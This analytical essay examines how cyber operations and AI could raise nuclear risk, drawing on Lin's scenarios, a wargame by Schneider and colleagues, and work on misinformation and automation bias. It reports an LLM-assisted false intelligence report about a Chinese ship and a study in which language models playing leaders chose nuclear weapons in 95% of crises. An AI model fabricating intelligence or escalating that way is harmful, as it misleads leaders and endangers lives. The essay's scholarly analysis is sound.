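No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had an exploit. That was only eight or nine teams, but about half of all teams had an exploit, so if exploits made no difference, the chance that all of these teams would have one is less than 1 in 200. The other differences in the table are less reliable. For example, the gap between 21% and 11% is only two or three teams.

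In the second scenario, 82% of teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those that also had a vulnerability. A little over 30% of teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Forty-three teams described plans to disable the neighbor's nuclear forces, and 39 of these plans included a cyber attack on NC3. Nineteen of those 39 plans combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes.

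Knowing about a vulnerability mostly made players cautious. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. But some teams responded by letting lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons or automating the launch. One team authorized its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its NC3, even if the neighbor had not used any.

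These results support Lin's third scenario best, since the team with a secret advantage did become bolder. They also suggest that a country that knows it is vulnerable, as in the fourth scenario, is unlikely to strike first out of fear but may loosen control over its weapons. The game did not test the spying scenario, because the researchers told vulnerable teams what the enemy could do, so no team found an intruder in the middle of a crisis and had to guess its purpose. It also did not test attacks on shared satellites.

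### Can players stand in for leaders?

The players were better qualified than the students who take part in many experiments. More than half described themselves as senior professionals, about 16% had nuclear expertise, and one person who played online had been a head of state. The players came from the United States and 34 other countries, but none came from Russia or China, the two adversaries in Lin's examples.

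Each team also wrote only one plan per scenario, with no opponent to react to it, so the game could not show how two governments' misreadings might reinforce each other over several days. The teams made their decisions as groups. One player who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team, but a US president's advisers cannot overrule the president on nuclear use.

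Real leaders would also bear the consequences, which could make them more cautious or more frightened than the players were, so the percentages are poor estimates of what a president would do. The comparison between teams is more useful because they all played under the same artificial conditions. It gives some reason to think that confidence in one's own cyber weapons is more dangerous than fear of someone else's.

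### Would separating the networks help?

Schneider explains the mixed evidence by arguing that a network's structure determines the risk. A network with many small nodes and many paths between them, like the internet, can keep working after losing many nodes, while a centralized network, with a few large hubs and few paths, can fail after losing only a few. Schneider combines network structure with entanglement to define four types of nuclear network.

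| | A few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Entangled with conventional forces** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| **Separate from conventional forces** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyber attack, but least efficient and most expensive |

Nuclear use is deliberate when a country chooses it as part of its strategy, and accidental when nobody chose it, for instance because somebody misunderstood an order. Large shared hubs carry the greatest risk of inadvertent use because they are attractive targets in a conventional war. A network of many small shared nodes has no such target, but its complexity makes accidents more likely.

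The entry for separate, centralized networks is surprising. If nuclear and conventional networks are separate, an attacker can be sure which one it is hitting. If the nuclear network also has only a few hubs, the attacker can be more confident that a few successful attacks will disable it. That confidence may tempt the attacker to strike first.

On Schneider's account, separating a centralized network would replace one nuclear danger with another, which complicates Lin's advice to reduce entanglement. But the table is a set of hypotheses that Schneider derives from network theory, and the wargames did not compare different kinds of network. She also seems undecided about which danger is greater. In her article, she suggests that inadvertent and accidental use may be more likely than deliberate use, but on the podcast she called deliberate escalation the most likely path to war.

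For satellites, Lin's advice probably still holds. Any regional war gives an enemy an ordinary military reason to attack a shared satellite, but much less reason to attack one that only watches for nuclear missiles. Schneider said on the podcast that everyone knew what the warning satellites were for during the Cold War, so attacking them would have been very escalatory. To take advantage of a separate network, an enemy would have to choose to start a nuclear war and trust a cyber attack to protect it from retaliation. Acton thinks a permanent "kill switch" for a country's nuclear command system is fanciful and that an attacker could hope for a temporary "pause button" at most. This is only partly reassuring, because the wargame players were confident in their exploits, and a leader might also believe in a kill switch that doesn't exist.

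Separating nuclear systems from conventional networks is riskier for command centers. These centers are few and have few links, partly because governments want tight control over who can order a launch. If the Pentagon only separated them, it would create the kind of network that Schneider thinks is most tempting to attack. Lin's proposed independent backup system would help, because an attacker would have to disable both systems. Schneider recommends either adding more centers and paths or better protecting the existing ones. She considers extra centers safer but more expensive, and they would also add some of the complexity that Lin wants to avoid.

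### Impact statements and crisis communication

Some entanglement will remain whatever the Pentagon does, so Lin also proposes two kinds of impact statement. The first would be part of US war plans. Planners who wanted to disable an enemy communications center, for example, would have to consider whether the enemy might see this as an attack on its nuclear forces. The second would apply to the design of US systems. Before adding a conventional mission to a warning satellite, officials would have to consider how this might affect nuclear decisions by the US and its enemy.

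One advantage of the statements is that they could make cyber and nuclear specialists talk to each other. *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (Defense One, 2021), written after four years of joint work with Chinese researchers, reports that cyber and nuclear staffs rarely work together. Cyber staff in particular may not know how their operations look to the other side's nuclear commanders.

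The statements would depend on good intelligence. Planners may not know which enemy systems serve nuclear forces, and Acton notes that the connections between networks are hard to map. Like an environmental impact statement, each one would require officials to consider a harm but wouldn't forbid them to cause it. Preparing one would still take little effort, and it could catch mistakes that planners make because nobody asked about that harm.

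Lin also wants nuclear adversaries to keep communication channels that would still work in a crisis. These would help most after an attack on shared satellites, when the attacker could explain that its aims were limited. They would help less with spying, because a government that admits to an intrusion will probably lose its access, and the other side has little reason to believe that it was only spying. In the secret-penetration scenario, A does not want to discuss what it has done, and in the malware scenario, A would use the channel to make its threat. Buchanan and Cunningham found in 2020 that the United States and China had no crisis channel specifically for cyber incidents and little prospect of official talks on the subject.

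Acton proposes restraint as well as communication. Governments could avoid the riskiest intrusions on their own or agree on shared rules of behavior. Schneider and colleagues are doubtful about a rule against hacking NC3, because their players found the exploit so hard to resist and no government could really verify its rivals' compliance.

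## How could corrupted information mislead leaders in a nuclear crisis?

Leaders can also make a disastrous decision because their information is wrong. Lin describes two ways this can happen. Official data from sensors, intelligence agencies or planning databases can be false because someone altered it or something failed. False or inflammatory public material can also reach leaders through social media and the rest of the internet, without anyone having to break into a military system.

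### How each route works

An intruder who only wanted to spy could still corrupt official data by causing a malfunction. In *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, Lin mentions hacker-induced malfunctions that delay or accidentally garble information in NC3, as well as misinformation that an adversary plants on purpose.

Official information can also be badly wrong without any hacker. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The false report led US forces to quickly prepare to intercept a ship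 from a nuclear power, as Biddle recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026). That title is too strong, since boarding a ship is far short of war. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and it is unclear how much the model and the analyst each contributed to the mistake.

In Lin's fifth hypothetical crisis, corrupted information reaches leaders through public sources. They still get verified analysis from their intelligence services, but they also look at social media and search results themselves, which nobody has to check. In his March 2026 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, Lin uses "corruption" to cover lies, provocative content, distractions, and true statements that mislead.

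Russia's claim in October 2022 that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb" is a possible example. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, relays an argument that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance. But Western governments publicly rejected Russia's claim, so the episode is better evidence that states try to mislead other leaders than that they succeed.

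In a passage reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), Lin argues that AI floods the information environment with plausible false leads that intelligence analysts have to treat as potentially meaningful. A president who has already seen a fake on social media could then encounter it again in an official briefing.

### The psychological argument

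Lin's argument about the public route goes back to *Three Tweets to Midnight*, a 2020 book he edited with Harold Trinkunas and Benjamin Loehrke. Its opening chapter, "Retweets to Midnight" (Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas 2020), starts from the assumption in many theories of deterrence that leaders are rational. A rational leader who expects retaliation will not attack, because the losses would outweigh the gains.

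Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking works well for most of daily life but badly for unfamiliar decisions with catastrophic consequences. Stress and deadlines encourage fast thinking, and so does social media, because posts are short, emotional, unverified, and stripped of context. A leader in a nuclear crisis may therefore never carefully compare the potential losses and gains, as deterrence requires.

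Jablanski and colleagues imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis in the age of social media. In 1962 President Kennedy had days to deliberate before he told the public about the Soviet missiles. Today, amateur analysts might publish satellite pictures of the sites first. Officials who wanted an invasion might leak the plan after Kennedy rejected it, and public anger might stop him from choosing which of Khrushchev's letters to answer.

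The same technology may also help by empowering people who make public information more accurate, according to *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2019), the Stanley Foundation's summary of a 2017 roundtable with the same title as the book. The amateurs who embarrass a president by publishing satellite pictures could also expose a fake within hours.

Part of Lin's case does not depend on psychology, since even a perfectly rational leader will make a bad decision if the information is false. In the 1980s, long before social media, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that misperception was a common reason for deterrence to fail. Lin's claim that social media makes leaders less rational is more doubtful. Jablanski and colleagues concede that psychological findings are "suggestive, but not dispositive" even about its effect on public opinion, because social media may reveal existing opinions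 more than it changes them.

### Does the evidence apply to leaders?

Most of the psychological evidence comes from ordinary people. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes one of them. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the US could win, but that a nuclear strike on a major city would end sooner and without further US troop deaths. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it, compared with 27.6% of a different group told it would kill 2 million. Slovic calls this psychic numbing, because people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims.

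The researchers then showed participants both strikes together. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but overall support for a nuclear strike rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller one, which would kill 100,000. The larger strike had made the smaller one look moderate. This could matter for a president, who also chooses from options that others have prepared.

None of the information in this experiment was false, so the experiment provides little evidence about how fakes mislead people. It does support another point that Slovic and Lin make, that giving leaders accurate information does not ensure they will weigh it well.

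Survey participants have no advisers, no experience of command and no responsibility for the result. In a chapter on behavioral approaches to nuclear strategy, Harrington and Downer doubt that cognitive psychology can contribute much. One difficulty is that nuclear crises are rare and all different, so researchers cannot check psychological findings against them the way economists can against millions of real purchases.

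An intelligence staff should protect a leader from many fakes, but it needs time and can itself make mistakes, as the report about the Chinese ship shows. Officials may also come to believe their own side's propaganda. Jablanski and colleagues cite Jeffrey Lewis's account of Russian arms control negotiators who insisted that US missile defense sites in Europe could hold nuclear missiles, a false story that Russian official sources had spread. Lewis thinks the negotiators had come to believe it, though negotiators also have reasons to insist on things they doubt.

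The claim that social media would distort a president's nuclear judgment is plausible but largely untested. Simulated crises could test it more directly, but the best-known evidence, a wargame by Schneider and colleagues, did not feed players false reports to see whether they noticed. The European Leadership Network (2026) is trying to build a digital tool that simulates top-level nuclear decisions under the combined pressure of deepfakes, AI, cyber operations and other technologies. A good experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without a false report, and with short and long deadlines.

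### Why short decision times matter

Time helps on both routes. On the official route, operators can check whether a warning came from a real sensor, and later data may show that no attack is coming. On the public route, other people can expose a fake, and leaders can calm down and think. Peter Singer, an analyst of military technology, estimates that leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and decide on a response (AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026)). He thinks hypersonic weapons that maneuver around sensors could reduce this to less than 10 minutes.

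An invented example shows why checking a warning is valuable. Suppose a real attack has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given day, the sensors always detect one, and a false warning has a one-in-100,000 chance. In a billion such days, there would be 1,000 real attacks and 10,000 false warnings, so a warning would be real only about 9% of the time. If attacks became ten times less likely, there would be 100 real attacks and still 10,000 false warnings, so a warning would be real about 1% of the time. Lin makes this point in his 2021 slides, where he says the risk of cyber failure becomes relatively higher as the probability of an attack on US land-based missiles falls.

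If a second sensor wrongly confirmed only one false warning in 100, it would reduce the 10,000 false warnings in the original example to 100, and a confirmed warning would be real about 91% of the time. But if both displays use the same corrupted data, the second adds no information and the figure stays at 9%.

The example also shows how the two routes could reinforce each other. Suppose a week of inflammatory fakes convinces a president that the daily chance of attack is one in 10,000. If a warning then arrives, the president will think it is 91% likely to be real, although the true figure is still 9%. Leaders should take warnings more seriously in a genuine crisis, because an attack is more likely, but fakes could lead them to do so for false reasons.

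### Launch on warning and missiles in silos

The deadline exists mostly because of missiles in silos. An enemy knows where the silos are, so a president who waits for the first explosions may lose many of the missiles in them. Missile submarines are much harder to find and could retaliate later.

In his slides, Lin says that giving up launch on warning would leave time to decide and to check the computers for faults. It would also make the threat of retaliation somewhat less credible, because an enemy might hope to destroy the silo missiles before they could be launched. Eliminating those missiles would reduce the risk further, since no president could feel pressure to launch them before losing them. In his 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin says elimination would "obviously" reduce the danger from mistaken warnings, but he takes no position on whether the United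 States should do it.

Supporters of silo missiles argue that an enemy would have to fire hundreds of warheads at the American interior to destroy hundreds of silos, which makes a small surprise attack pointless. Without silos, they say, the enemy could concentrate on a few submarine and bomber bases and on finding the submarines at sea. They add that commanders can communicate more easily with silos than with submarines, and that the option to launch on warning has some value even if no president would ever use it, because an enemy cannot be sure it won't be used.

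Silo missiles are also insurance against a breakthrough in finding submarines. As an example of how AI could increase nuclear risk, Lin says that an adversary that combined AI with advanced sensors might locate submarines and be tempted to strike first. The more likely this is, the riskier it is to rely on submarines alone.

Lin's cyber argument is stronger against launch on warning than against keeping silo-based missiles. Giving up launch on warning would give leaders most of the extra time he wants, and an enemy would still have to attack every silo. But a frightened president could reverse that policy in minutes, while dismantled missiles would take much longer to replace.

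### AI and the training tape

In November 1979, somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational US command computer, causing a false alarm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have judged the attack real. A realistic training tape contains the signals that a real attack would produce, so somebody has to look outside the data to detect the mistake. Lin's November 2025 slides, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, list this "test tape" problem among the things AI cannot fix.

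Lin is right about an AI that sees only the warning data. But designers could also give it the training schedule or a separate feed from each radar, and it might detect that the radars had picked up nothing. Those connections would add complexity, and an intruder could also falsify the data they carry.

People may not question the AI's conclusion because of automation bias, the tendency to trust computers too much. McDermott (2026) examines a related bias in connection with nuclear deterrence, the "illusion of validity", which makes people overconfident in a judgment when the evidence fits together well. The data on a good training tape fits together perfectly.

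### Why a human "in the loop" may not be enough

The United States, Britain and France have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Lin welcomes these promises but thinks they do not go far enough. A fully automated system could process the sensor data and give the president a confident recommendation. The president would still make the final decision, but would know only what the AI had reported.

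It is unclear whether the loop in "human in the loop" includes the assessment of warning data or only the order to launch. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least make governments discuss what the human is supposed to do. He also notes that the United States has not promised to keep a human in the loop for anti-satellite weapons. China might see an AI-assisted launch of a US missile interceptor and wrongly conclude that it was aimed at a satellite.

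### Which uses of AI are less risky?

Lin expects many uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise to be harmless or helpful, and he does not want to keep it out. He gives six conditions that make a use less risky and applies them to the five functions of nuclear command and control in what he calls a "strawman assessment", a rough first version for others to criticize.

| Condition | Force management | Situation monitoring | Planning | Decision-making | Force direction |
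|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Businesses use AI for something similar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but | Yes |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| People can check the output against facts | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
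| Safeguards can limit the worst failures | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |

Force management meets all six conditions. It includes maintenance, where AI could predict which parts are about to fail. Decision-making meets almost none.

The entry on review time for situation monitoring looks too optimistic. Analysts may have weeks to study a new missile base, but situation monitoring also includes warning of an attack, which allows only minutes for review. Lin says officials should assess AI function by function, and this case suggests they need to divide the functions further.

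Lin also says that a use is more likely to make sense the more conditions it meets, but he concedes that the conditions have no common scale. Officials should be careful about just counting them. For example, the report on the Chinese ship would have met the condition about business use, since many companies use language models to write reports. But a mistake could have had serious consequences, and the surest way to check the cargo was to take the dangerous step of boarding the ship.

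Some uses of AI could strengthen human control. The Defense Department continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as financial trouble, drug misuse or security violations. AI could search the many records and flag cases for a human to review. It could also help confirm the identity of people entering a nuclear site, for instance by recognizing how they walk. Lin expects AI to help less with missile warning. Physics limits how early sensors can detect an attack, so AI may not give leaders much more time.

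### Does Lin underestimate AI?

Lin claims in his 2025 article that machine learning cannot create new facts and that its results are "a reorganization or reinterpretation of what is already known". Developments in 2026 contradict this, because AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics whose answers nobody had known. Proofs by human mathematicians also only draw out what the axioms already imply, so that is no reason to discount the AI results.

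Lin's main nuclear argument does not depend on the claim. Unlike a mathematical problem, which contains everything needed to solve it and has a proof others can check, a warning screen may not show the crucial fact of whether the signals come from missiles or from a tape. No amount of intelligence can tell the two apart if they would produce identical data.

Lin also says that AI handles "unknown unknowns" no better than people do and is unlikely to make leaders more confident about an adversary's intentions. These judgments are less secure, because a more capable AI might be good at suggesting innocent explanations for an alarm or noticing that an apparent attack closely resembles a recent exercise. But people also find it harder to contradict a system that is nearly always right, even when it is wrong, so better AI could make automation bias worse.

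### Would AI or humans start the war?

In an article published in the Bulletin on October 2, 2026, Slovic and Lin focus mainly on people's weaknesses. They argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending any harm. The Bulletin's summary lists three mechanisms: AI amplifies blind spots in human judgment, speeds up escalation and overwhelms leaders with information. In one of Slovic and Lin's examples, an AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for something worse.

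Singer reaches a similar conclusion in the AI Frontiers article. He criticizes the attention given to experiments such as one at King's College London, in which language models playing national leaders turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. He thinks real leaders will never delegate the decision to use them, because politicians trust their own judgment and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none about nuclear decisions. Singer expects AI to make war more likely through arms races, misperception and faster weapons, but he expects humans to keep making the choice.

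Lin and Singer agree that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. They differ more about AI advice. Singer says leaders would not blindly follow an AI against their own judgment, while Lin worries about automation bias. Singer is probably right about open disagreements between a president and a machine. But AI may shape a president's judgment long before any such disagreement, through an analyst several levels down whose report does not look like a machine's advice.

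Singer may also be too confident that governments will refuse to automate nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, discuss how AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which would give a government a reason to use it. Some teams in the wargame by Schneider and colleagues did automate the launch.

Slovic and Lin want institutional safeguards that protect leaders from their worst impulses. Safeguards that slow a president down would be hard to combine with launch on warning. Lin and Singer both see some value in limiting weapons that shorten decision time. Singer would start with hypersonic weapons, while Lin suggests bans on anti-satellite weapons, weapons that strike the ground from space, and submarine-launched missiles that fly low to arrive sooner. Lin considers such limits more realistic than a treaty on military AI because satellites can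 observe missile tests, but inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running.
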